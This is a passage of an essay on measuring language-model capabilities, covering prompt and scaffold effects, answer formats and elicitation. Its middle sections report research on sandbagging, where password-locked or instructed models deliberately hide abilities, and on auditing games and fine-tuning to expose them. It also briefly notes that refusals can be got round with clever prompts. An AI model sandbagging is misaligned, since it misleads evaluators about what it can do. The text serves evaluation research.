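They call the first *auxiliary oversight*, which means taking every failure as proof that the model lacks the ability. For example, an evaluator can test grammar by asking a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The model then has to make an explicit judgement about language and report it as a 1 or a 2. Hu and Frank instead compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two sentences, and the models often did better on this test. Like most people, a model can favour grammatical sentences without being good at answering questions about them.

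An unequal comparison can also hide a capability. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Some obstacles are inside the model. A small network learning modular addition (the kind people use with clock times) can develop a general method while it still stores memorised answers to the sums in its training data. The memorised answers interfere with the method, so the network does badly on new sums until further training removes them. Millière and Rathkopf would say the network had the ability before then. But no user could have got correct answers to new sums from it at that stage, so for practical purposes it couldn't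 add.

The second error Millière and Rathkopf describe, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a success because the model didn't get there the way a human would. If a network adds by a strange method that also works on numbers that weren't in its training data, they count it as able to add. They don't count a huge table of memorised sums as able to add, because it can't answer a sum it doesn't contain.

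This is the right test, but its result depends on which sums matter. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a table with 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries would answer every question about adding two of them. No test limited to these sums could distinguish the table from a general method, and the difference doesn't matter to a user who never needs any other sum. The table fails only if the ability in question is addition in general.

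### The conditional account

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin start from an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. On their account, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions, such as the prompt, the sampling settings and the software around the model, under which it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. A model that fails under one prompt may therefore still have the ability, since another prompt might work.

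In their sense, a model "tries" to do X if aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. This doesn't assume that the model has intentions. They suggest testing it by changing the input. The output should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't.

Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the evaluator changes 23 to 24, the model still answers 57, so it was following the instruction and not adding. Now suppose the prompt tells the model to answer the original sum with a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to pick 57. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" shouldn't affect a model that is adding, but this one will probably pick another number. Evaluators can check for memorised answers similarly, by altering a familiar problem so that the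 old answer is wrong.

Harding and Sharadin also apply this account to models trained to refuse harmful requests. They argue that the training mostly changes how often a model tries to comply, and leaves its success rate when it does try largely unchanged. This would explain why users can often get round the refusals with a cleverly worded prompt.

If training ensured that no prompt could ever make a model try a task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem. One fix they consider is to require that the model has some action practically available to it that would lead to success. For a language model, this means it must have a reasonable probability of producing suitable text.

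The test for trying can also inflate a model's success rate. To apply the account, an evaluator discards the answers that don't count as attempts and measures the success rate among the rest. Suppose a model gets sums right half the time, at random, and makes a different mistake each time it goes wrong. The evaluator asks for each sum in two wordings and keeps only the sums where the two answers match. Those are the sums the model got right both times, on average a quarter of the total, so its measured success rate is 100% instead of 50%.

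Discarding answers can create a selection effect, as it did when CTI-Bench gave a model 100% based on two readable answers out of 1,000. Harding and Sharadin warn that a result is less reliable when the model tries to answer only a narrow range of questions. They don't insist on this test, and suggest that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model to find out what it was doing. Evaluators who use the test should at least report how many answers they discarded.

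### Capability as expected success

Others doubt that there is any fact about capability apart from the conditions of use. Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, write that capability is "not a protocol-free constant". They begin with one question under one set of instructions:

$$c_m(x, y; \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_m(\cdot \mid x, \pi)}\,[h(r, y)]$$

Here *m* is the model, *x* is the question and *y* is the correct answer. The symbol π is the interaction protocol, which includes the model's standing instructions and any rules about format or style. (This is narrower than "protocol" as used so far, which also covers the items and the marking.) The model's reply is *r*, and *p*ₘ(· | *x*, π) gives the probability of each possible reply to *x* under π. The function *h* marks the reply against the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and 𝔼 is the expected value, or long-run average. So *c*ₘ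 is the average mark the model would get if it answered the same question many times under the same protocol.

Capability is then the average of these averages:

$$\mathrm{Cap}(m) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\pi} P(x,y)\,Q(\pi)\,c_m(x,y;\pi)$$

The two Σ signs add up *c*ₘ over every question and every "reasonable" protocol. *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of a given question and *Q*(π) is the probability of a given protocol, so common questions and protocols count for more. An ordinary benchmark score estimates the same quantity with π fixed at a single protocol.

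Suppose a model solves 80% of problems under one prompt and 40% under another. If users choose each prompt half the time, its capability, averaged over users, is 60%. If nine users in ten choose the first prompt, it is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. Only the users differ between the two cases. This is odd if capability is meant to be a property of the model, but the average is useful to a company that wants to know how well the model will work for its customers.

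The size of the problem depends on which protocols count as reasonable. Song and colleagues tried various ordinary system prompts on three multiple-choice benchmarks and found that the standard deviation of a model's average score ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points, depending on the model. Differences that small hardly matter to most users. A much wider set of protocols, including some that severely limit reply length, would produce much larger differences.

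An average across prompts can also hide an ability that appears under only some of them. A model that solves every problem under one prompt and none under another has an average capability of 50%, and so does a model that solves half the problems under either prompt. A user who can pick the prompt should want the first model. Song and colleagues therefore report the spread alongside the average. They don't claim to rule out mimicry, since a model that has memorised the benchmark will get full marks and you can't tell from a correct answer alone whether it came from memory.

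*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of success, under a fixed computing budget, reaches a set threshold. This rules out lucky guesses, but the right threshold depends on the use. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts is of little use to someone who asks once, but someone who can check each answer and make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one that works, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

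### How much help is too much

All these accounts allow an evaluator to improve the conditions before deciding that a model lacks an ability. At some point the improvements start doing the work. Suppose a model attempts 100 arithmetic problems written in words, and the evaluator adds one kind of help at a time:

| Help added at each step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None, with room only for a one-line answer | 30 |
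| Room to write out its reasoning | 60 |
| Two worked examples of other problems | 70 |
| A tool that runs computer code | 90 |
| A worked solution to the problem itself | 99 |

The step from 30 to 60 seems to reveal a capability the model already had, because the model writes all the reasoning itself. The step from 90 to 99 comes from the model copying answers the evaluator supplied. People disagree about the steps in between.

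One such disagreement concerns analogies between strings of letters. If ABC changes to ABE, for example, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet and found that the models did worse, which they took as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do poorly unless they can run code.

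Millière and Rathkopf propose settling such disputes by asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the model that explain its success in normal circumstances. If the model works out the analogy correctly and then miscounts, a code tool removes an obstacle. Researchers may have to study the model's internal workings to find out whether this is what happened. Even then, someone could insist that handling an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy. That disagreement would be about what the ability is, and more data about the model wouldn't resolve it.

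Pfungst found that Clever Hans could answer a question only if his questioner knew the answer, so the questioner was doing the arithmetic. In some cases, an evaluator can use a similar method and check whether the help given to a model contains information about the particular problem. A worked solution to that problem does, so it fails the check. Two worked examples and a code tool are the same for all 100 problems, and if the evaluator chose them before choosing the problems, they can't have been tailored to give away the answers.

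But help that is the same for every problem can still supply the ability under test. If the claim is that the model can multiply long numbers, the success should be attributed to the code tool, which does the multiplying. Turning a word problem into a calculation is a different part of the job, and a tool that only runs code couldn't solve any of the problems without it.

Another difficulty is that worked examples may teach the model something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary device, an electro-fink, that is connected to a dead wire and makes it live whenever something is about to touch it, so anyone who tests the wire finds it live. Examples in a prompt, or further training, might similarly give the model an ability it lacked before, in which case the test would be manufacturing the ability, in Eddington's terms.

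### Admissible conditions

The best way to handle these cases is to state capabilities relative to a set of allowed conditions. Philosophers similarly say that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not when struck in it. Both statements are true, and there is no need to argue about which describes the glass's real fragility. Similarly, the model in the table can solve 60 of the problems on its own with room to reason, and the model together with worked examples and a code tool can solve 90.

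This would be worthless if evaluators could choose whichever conditions gave the result they wanted. Any model can solve any problem under conditions that include the solution. The class of conditions must therefore exclude help that supplies the ability in question, and evaluators should settle the class before they see the scores. Within those limits, they should choose the class to suit the decision that depends on the claim.

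A company that buys access to a model through a website needs to know what the model can do under conditions its staff can create. Staff can change the prompt but not the hidden software, and they will use some prompts more often than others, so an average like that of Song and colleagues suits them. A researcher comparing models with people should give both equivalent instructions and practice. Giving every model the same prompt may make a comparison between models unfair, because a prompt that suits one can hinder another. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend finding the best conditions for each model separately.

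For an official worried about cyberattacks, the conditions that count are any an attacker could arrange and afford, and the model's best result matters more than its average. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks every harmful reply from a model, so nobody can use the filtered service to write an attack. If someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), they get the model without the filter. The model therefore has a capability that the filtered service lacks, and which of the two the official should test depends on whether theft is a realistic threat.

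Stating the class of conditions also lets an evaluator gather evidence that a model can't do something. If a capability requires only that *some* set of conditions would bring success, no number of failures can disprove it, because there is always another prompt to try. If the class is limited, the evaluator can test a sample of it. The class that matters for security includes every method a skilled attacker might think of, so it is often too large to sample well. A claim that the model is incapable then depends on an estimate of how likely the untried methods are to work.

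## Experiments on models whose abilities are known in advance

An evaluator's report that a model can't do something is only as reliable as the methods used to elicit the ability. Researchers can test those methods on models whose abilities they already know. They build a model that has an ability but doesn't show it by default, then measure how much of the ability each method recovers.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the design that most later work follows. A *password-locked model* performs well when its prompt contains a certain phrase, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The lock is a deliberate case of masking. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is what an ordinary test would report. Elicitation methods have to close the gap without the password:

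$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with password} - \text{locked score}}$$

If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 65% after elicitation, the elicitation method has recovered 45 of the 60 points lost to locking, or 75%. The password must contain no hints about the problems, because hints would raise the score with the password above what the model could do by itself.

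### What training recovers

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about seven billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They then tried to unlock the models by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case good answers to similar problems (demonstrations).

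On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on the reference explanations of faulty code never brought the model up to its score with the password, probably because the model couldn't imitate those explanations well.

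Poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability, no matter how many were used. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their scores with the password. Evaluators may face this problem when they test for an ability that no available demonstrator can match.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise good answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the performance on code and code explanations. It did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward. It recovered nothing from models that produced random text when locked.

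### Comparing prompts, examples and training

Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tried prompting, fine-tuning and *steering*, which alters a model's internal activity while it answers. They also built a kind of locked model with extra training meant to make the hidden ability harder to recover. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on code.

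Le and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the gap, depending on the model. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than with its password. A new form of steering, which sets part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, recovered 94% to 101%. Adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. But neither fine-tuning nor steering recovered more than 19% on a model of the harder kind that they built, although it still performed almost normally with its password.

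Even 19% may overstate the success. One of the eleven ordinary locked models had a gap of 98 points, so its locked score was at most 2%. A method that only made this model guess among four options would appear to recover about a quarter of the gap, without recovering any knowledge of science.

The best method also varies from model to model. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted four models to do badly on MMLU and gave them an incentive to do so. They then tried to undo the effect in several ways. They put five worked examples in the prompt, wrote the opening of the model's reply to commit it to giving the correct answer, and fine-tuned the models on four demonstrations, training only a small set of added weights.

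| Model | Score when told to do badly | With five worked examples | With the reply's opening supplied | After light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 31% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 42% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 28% | 74% |

An evaluator who tried only worked examples would have learned a lot about Qwen but been misled about Mistral, whose score fell. Fine-tuning helped every model, but its results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points for Qwen. More data helped. Fine-tuning all of Qwen's weights on 16 demonstrations produced an average of 74%, with a standard deviation of two points.

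Fine-tuning did much worse on a password-locked Mistral model from *The Elicitation Game*. Five worked examples brought the model to 58%, light fine-tuning to 39% and full fine-tuning to 28%. These results are hard to reconcile with the near-complete recoveries Le and colleagues report for fine-tuning, although the two papers used different models and training set-ups. Until someone explains the difference, evaluators should try several methods before concluding that an ability is absent.

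*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study involving AISI, tested whether evaluators could identify models that were sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team had to identify those two. Using mainly prompts and the models' written answers, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. Its prompts often raised the scores of honest models as much as those of sandbagging ones.

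Training worked better. After fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task, both models that hid abilities recovered their full performance on it. One of these results came from an analysis after the game, because the team had run out of time. But the same training improved some honest models. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, so the team kept suspecting it of hiding abilities.

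### Separating revealing from teaching

When a model without a password lock improves after training, it may have learned something new, or the training may have revealed an ability that the original prompt didn't elicit. The same uncertainty applies to locked models. One gained about 35 points on a set of computer security challenges after training on one demonstration, but only 13 when given its password, so removing the lock can't by itself account for the other 22 or so.

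Taylor and colleagues also found a clear case of teaching. In their version of noughts and crosses, the opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves from a single demonstration. In most cases, training raised the score to nearly 100%. This is mimicry, because a model that has memorised one winning sequence hasn't learned to play the game.

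The scores before and after training can't settle the matter. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and both can improve with training. They propose measuring how much the model had to learn along the way:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right]$$

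Here ℓᵢ measures how badly the model predicts the answer to training example *i* just before training on it, and *L*_test is the fully trained model's average error on new examples. Both are in bits. Suppose two models start with an error of 2 bits and finish, after ten examples, with an error of 0.2. The first drops to 0.2 after one example and stays there, so its errors exceed *L*_test by a total of 1.8 bits. The second improves by an equal amount with each example, and its total is 9.9 bits. We'd expect the first pattern if the model already had the ability and only needed to identify the task.

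*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information, often from a single example, can produce a large share of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap it studied. But fast improvement doesn't prove that the ability was already there, because models also learn answer formats quickly, and one demonstration was enough to teach the winning moves in noughts and crosses.

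A more direct check is to give the same training to a control, a model known to lack the ability. Suppose the tested model rises from 10% to 70% and the control from 10% to 25%. The control had no hidden ability to reveal, so its 15-point gain must have come from learning. If the two models learn alike, at most 15 points of the tested model's 60-point gain came from learning, and at least 45 came from an ability it already had.

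Teaching probably contributed less than 15 points, because training can't teach the model to solve problems it could already solve. Out of every 100 problems, the control initially failed 90 and learned to solve 15 of them, or one in six. If the tested model could already solve 54 of the 90 problems it failed, it had 36 left to learn, and at the same rate it would learn 6 of them. The 60-point rise would then consist of 54 points from ability that training revealed and 6 points from ability that training taught.

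The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the models learn alike. If the tested model learns twice as much from each demonstration as the control, teaching could explain 30 of its 60 points. If it learns four times as much, teaching could explain the whole rise. Equal starting scores don't show that the models learn alike, since a large, broadly trained model may pick up a new skill faster than a small one with the same low score. In the auditing game, the evaluators' honest comparison model had eight billion parameters, while the models hiding abilities had 70 billion. Comparing their responses to prompts was misleading, because even honest models differed in which prompts worked well on them.

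An evaluator can test the assumption by teaching both models something neither could already know, such as an invented cipher. If the tested model gains 20 points and the control gains 10 from the same demonstrations, the evaluator should allow for the tested model learning about twice as fast. This is only a rough guide, because a model that learns ciphers quickly may not learn chemistry quickly.

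The ideal control would be identical to the tested model except for the ability. Researchers can come close to this with small models. Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny networks to apply sequences of 32 simple functions, and a locked network's weak behaviour left out half of those functions. A network of the same size trained only on the weak behaviour would make a good control. For a large commercial model, such a control could require a second full training run with the relevant material removed.

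If the evaluator has to use an existing model as the control, a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because the control could have the same hidden ability as the tested model. Some of the control's 15 points would then be revealed ability, and subtracting all of them would underestimate the tested model's hidden ability. If the aim is to show that the tested model already had the ability, that is a safer error than overlooking the contribution of teaching.

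Evaluators can also choose demonstrations that couldn't have taught the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from the same weak model that the locks made them imitate. This slightly increased scores on two of the four tasks, though much less than good demonstrations did. In another experiment, training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. A model is unlikely to learn one subject from facts about another. But general habits can carry over between tasks, and in the auditing game, training on a coding problem raised the honest comparison model's score on part of a reasoning benchmark by 10 points.

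In the checklist for its own elicitation experiments, AISI asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and guard against leaks of test data. They also report methods that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. It would be useful to add to any such baseline a control for whether the method taught the model the ability instead of eliciting it, particularly when the method involves training.

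### Artificial locks and ordinary failures

The results on locked models may not carry over to abilities that a real test happens to miss, because an artificial lock may be unusually easy to open. The researchers have often just trained the model to do the task well when it is given the password, so good answers may be easier to elicit than they would be for a neglected ability. Greenblatt and colleagues found that their tiny networks needed two to four times as much data to unlock when the lock was part of training from the start as when it was added later. They warn that their results are weaker evidence about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate ones.

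A capability that researchers hide deliberately can also be harder to elicit than one hidden by an ordinary flaw in a test. *The Elicitation Game* designed its harder models to resist elicitation, whereas an evaluator who notices a faulty prompt, such as the one with the stray placeholder in CyberMetric, can easily fix it.

A method that recovers one kind of hidden ability may fail on another. Le and colleagues fitted their steering method to models that had been told to do badly, then tried it on password-locked versions, where it recovered almost nothing. The method also requires examples of the model answering honestly. When they had to find these examples without using the password, recovery on a set of questions about hazardous knowledge fell to about 28%.

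The number of built models is also small. Fine-tuning recovered most of the gap on all eleven ordinary password-locked models that Le and colleagues tested. Even if they were a random sample of hidden abilities, a method that fails in 24% of cases would have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all eleven. But they all had the same kind of lock, so the failure rate on abilities hidden in other ways could be higher.

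Experiments on locked models also test only for obstacles inside the model. Even if fine-tuning fully recovers an ability, a limit on reply length or a faulty answer extractor might still hide it. An evaluator can look for such obstacles by running an unlocked model with a known ability through the whole protocol and checking whether its score reflects that ability.

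## Experiments that keep the model and change the test

Researchers have to build locked models specially, but they can run a simpler experiment on any model, including commercial ones that outsiders can't retrain. They give the model the same test items under two protocols and compare the scores. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the protocol caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

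Chance can change a score more than many people assume. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, using three models and two scaffolds. Depending on which run they picked, a score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points under the same protocol. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. A three-point gap between two protocols, each run once, is therefore weak evidence that the change in protocol affected the score.

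### Wording and instructions

Rewording the prompt is the smallest change an evaluator can make. In the trials described earlier, Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, and the average scores stayed within about six points of each other. The model's scores varied about as much when nothing changed. Each of the 198 questions is worth half a point, so the trials could easily have missed an effect of two or three points, but they make a very large effect unlikely for that model on that benchmark.

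Published scores on the same benchmark are about as stable. Epoch AI compared the scores reported for eight leading models with its own results. GPT-5, for instance, had a reported score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's test. The largest of the eight gaps was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant.

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation framework whose leaderboards usually give every model the same fixed prompt. When each model had its best prompt instead, scores rose by an average of 6%, and the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

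Most of that gain came from asking the models to reason step by step, which raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%. Putting HELM's instruction into a new layout had first raised it from 60.5% to 61.4%, and software that searched for the best worked examples and instructions then added a tenth of a point. The importance of step-by-step reasoning probably explains why Epoch AI saw so little change. It ran gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, so the model would have reasoned at length under any of the prompts. The only reasoning model that Aali and colleagues tested, o3 Mini, gained the least from a better prompt, at 2.3 points, while the small model Qwen3 4B gained 12.6.

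On a benchmark of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7% when each model had its best prompt. o3 Mini's 13-point lead therefore depended on the prompt, but Claude's 0.6-point lead is too small to be meaningful because each score has a margin of error of about three points. Aali and colleagues also chose each model's best prompt by its score on the test questions, which slightly inflates these best-prompt scores.

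### Answer format

A bigger change is to remove the answer options from a multiple-choice question. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open versions. This experiment was part of a project on safety benchmarks, which measure how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. The project's main study, on scaffolds, was separate and covered six models and 60,112 marked replies.

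| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The fall on MMLU is unsurprising because a model that can't recall an answer may still recognise or guess it. If a model knows 76.2% of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, it will score 76.2 + 23.8/4, or about 82%, on the multiple-choice version, so guessing alone could account for about six of the nine points. Three of the 50 open questions were also faulty because they still referred to options the model could no longer see. Leaving them out reduced the multiple-choice advantage from 8.8 to 6.0 points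 in the replies produced without a scaffold.

Gringras suggests that the options may have lowered scores on the sycophancy questions by showing models the answer that would please the user, but didn't test this. The change in format also affected models unequally. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice version, scoring 57.1% to Claude Opus 4.6's 42.1%, but Opus led in the open version, 75.0% to 60.0%.

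The experiment changed the marking as well as the format. Software read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice replies, while another language model judged the open ones. Some of the 19.6 points may therefore come from the judge, and measuring how many would require marking the same answers in different ways.

### A scaffold that removed the options

In the main study, one of Gringras's scaffolds, map-reduce, removed the answer options as a side effect. It has the model split a question into smaller ones and answer each in a separate call. A final call then sees the original question and the partial answers, and chooses an option. Gringras inspected a sample of these calls and found signs of answer options in half of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the smaller questions. Map-reduce lowered the average safety score from 75.9% to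 68.6%. Two other scaffolds, which kept the question whole, each lowered it by less than a percentage point.

With map-reduce, Opus became 16.8 points more sycophantic and Llama 4 Maverick became 18.8 points less so on the same questions. The average changed by only 0.4 points, so an evaluator who saw just that figure would conclude that map-reduce had no effect on sycophancy.

Removing the answer options can't explain this by itself. In the format experiment, both models resisted the user more often without them, Opus by 32.9 points and Llama by 14.3. If map-reduce had only turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, both models should have improved.

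Map-reduce also breaks up the question, and the smaller questions may leave out the user's opinion, which could weaken a model's usual response to it. Llama resisted the user's opinion only 15% of the time on the multiple-choice items in the format experiment, so it had a lot of room to improve when the opinion was missing. Opus resisted much more often, so it had more room to get worse. The final call also had to turn a set of partial answers into a single choice, which could have undone a balanced answer from Opus. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has tested it.

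Gringras tested the effect of restoring the options on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. Without a scaffold, Opus gave 189 safe answers. Map-reduce cut this to 157, and adding the options to every call brought it back to 186. Llama fell from 158 to 143 under map-reduce and stayed at 143 when the options were restored. So Opus relied heavily on seeing the options, at least on these questions, while Llama's losses had some other cause. The restored version also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped Opus too. The same change to a test can help one model and not another, so researchers should report results for each model and not just the average.

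### Harder ways of answering the same question

In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank gave language models easier and harder ways to show the same ability, such as choosing between two answers or producing one from scratch. The harder ways lowered scores, especially for models that were small or had little training. A demanding format could therefore exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one in the tested ability.

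Among current models, the obstacle may affect the stronger ones more. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 60 problems about keeping score. Each problem lists the points that three people start with, then three to seven gains, losses or transfers, and asks for one person's final total. In the strictest protocol, the model must reply with only the final number, within 16 tokens, and gets no credit if the reply contains more than one number. The researchers then varied the instruction, the token limit and the marking rule. The table shows how many of the 1,080 answers were correct.

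| Instruction and token limit | Correct if only one number is allowed | Correct if the last number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the number, 16 tokens | 342 | 355 |
| Give only the number, 512 tokens | 342 | 550 |
| Write out the steps, 512 tokens | 2 | 950 |

These results show that changing one thing at a time can mislead. Under the strictest protocol, raising only the token limit does not improve the score, and changing only the marking rule adds 13 correct answers. An evaluator might reasonably conclude that neither matters, yet making both changes adds 208. With a higher token limit, some models wrote out their working and reached the right answer, but the strict rule gave them no credit because the working contained other numbers. Evaluators who suspect that two obstacles are acting together need to test the changes in combination.

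Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 under the strictest protocol, where all of its replies hit the 16-token limit. It scored 60 out of 60 when it was allowed 512 tokens and the last number in its reply was graded as the answer. The only other model to score zero was Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model.

Hou and colleagues used the strict protocol to measure whether models can keep track of changes without writing out the steps. Sonnet's 60 reflects a different ability, because it wrote the steps out. Falcon3-10B, a small open model, got 20 right under the strictest protocol, 20 again with more room, and all 60 when told to write out its steps. None of its short replies hit the limit, so 20 is a reasonable measure of how well it does without written steps. Sonnet's zero is not such a measure, because its replies were too long for the limit.

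These experiments can show that the protocol affects the score, but not which protocol is right. If a model scores 40% under one protocol and 60% under another, the cause could be masking under the first or mimicry under the second. To tell which, an evaluator needs to define the ability being tested and have further evidence, such as the record of which replies Sonnet failed to finish.

### How much the scaffold matters

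For agents, evaluators can change the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same. Epoch AI calls the scaffold the biggest influence on overall performance on SWE-bench Verified. Switching scaffolds on that benchmark produced the 11% difference for GPT-5 mentioned earlier and a difference of up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in the scaffold Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. (A separate breakdown of outcomes in the paper counts slightly fewer successes, which would make the largest gap 10 points instead of 8.)

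These results conflict less than they seem. With 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so Vats and Golev can't rule out a difference as large as Epoch AI's. They also gave all three scaffolds nearly identical system prompts, with the same advice on how to debug and test. Scaffolds usually differ in their prompts as well as their tools, so this removed part of that difference.

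Epoch AI's figures, however, are the largest gaps it reports, and the largest of several gaps partly reflects luck. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good and an evaluator runs each once, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By chance alone, the best and worst scores will differ by about 4.6 points on average.

Another reason is that a scaffold matters more when the model is short of a resource the scaffold can manage. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When the model's context window was limited to 20,480 tokens, the better configuration raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. It also helped three other models without being adjusted for them. When the original model had a much larger context window, the two configurations had similar results on the same benchmark. An evaluator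 who tested only one of these conditions could report either a large scaffold effect or almost none.

The effect also depends on how well the model and scaffold suit each other. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The scaffold made little difference to how many tasks they solved, except that the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi scaffold. *EverydayBench* (2026) shows that scaffolds can still have large effects on recent models. It had agents do ordinary digital work, such as looking things up and making plans. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of the 77 tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, but only 22% in Goose and 13% in Qwen Code. OpenAI may have developed the model and scaffold to work together, but the comparison doesn't show whether this caused the difference.

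Two scaffolds with the same success rate can fail in different ways. In Vats and Golev's experiment, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK succeeded equally often, but OpenHands-SDK submitted several wrong solutions with each model, while OpenCode submitted none and ran out of time more often with MiniMax. The success rate doesn't show this difference, which would matter to someone who has to check the agent's work.

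### Forty times the tokens

The scaffolds appeared to differ far more in token use. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With Qwen, the figures were 1,147,740 and 28,142. The agents took a similar number of turns in both scaffolds, so either OpenCode used many more tokens per turn or the scaffolds counted tokens differently.

Differences in how the scaffolds count tokens probably explain much of the 40-fold ratio. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks with Qwen, so its total was about 675,000 tokens, or 13,500 per task. At 18 turns per task, that is only 750 tokens a turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A coding agent normally sends its instructions and the whole history of its work to the model at every turn, which would be hard to fit into 750 tokens. Vats and Golev list differences in accounting as a possible cause. They also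 argue that the ratio is robust because it uses the totals that each scaffold reports, but that doesn't make it robust if the scaffolds count different things.

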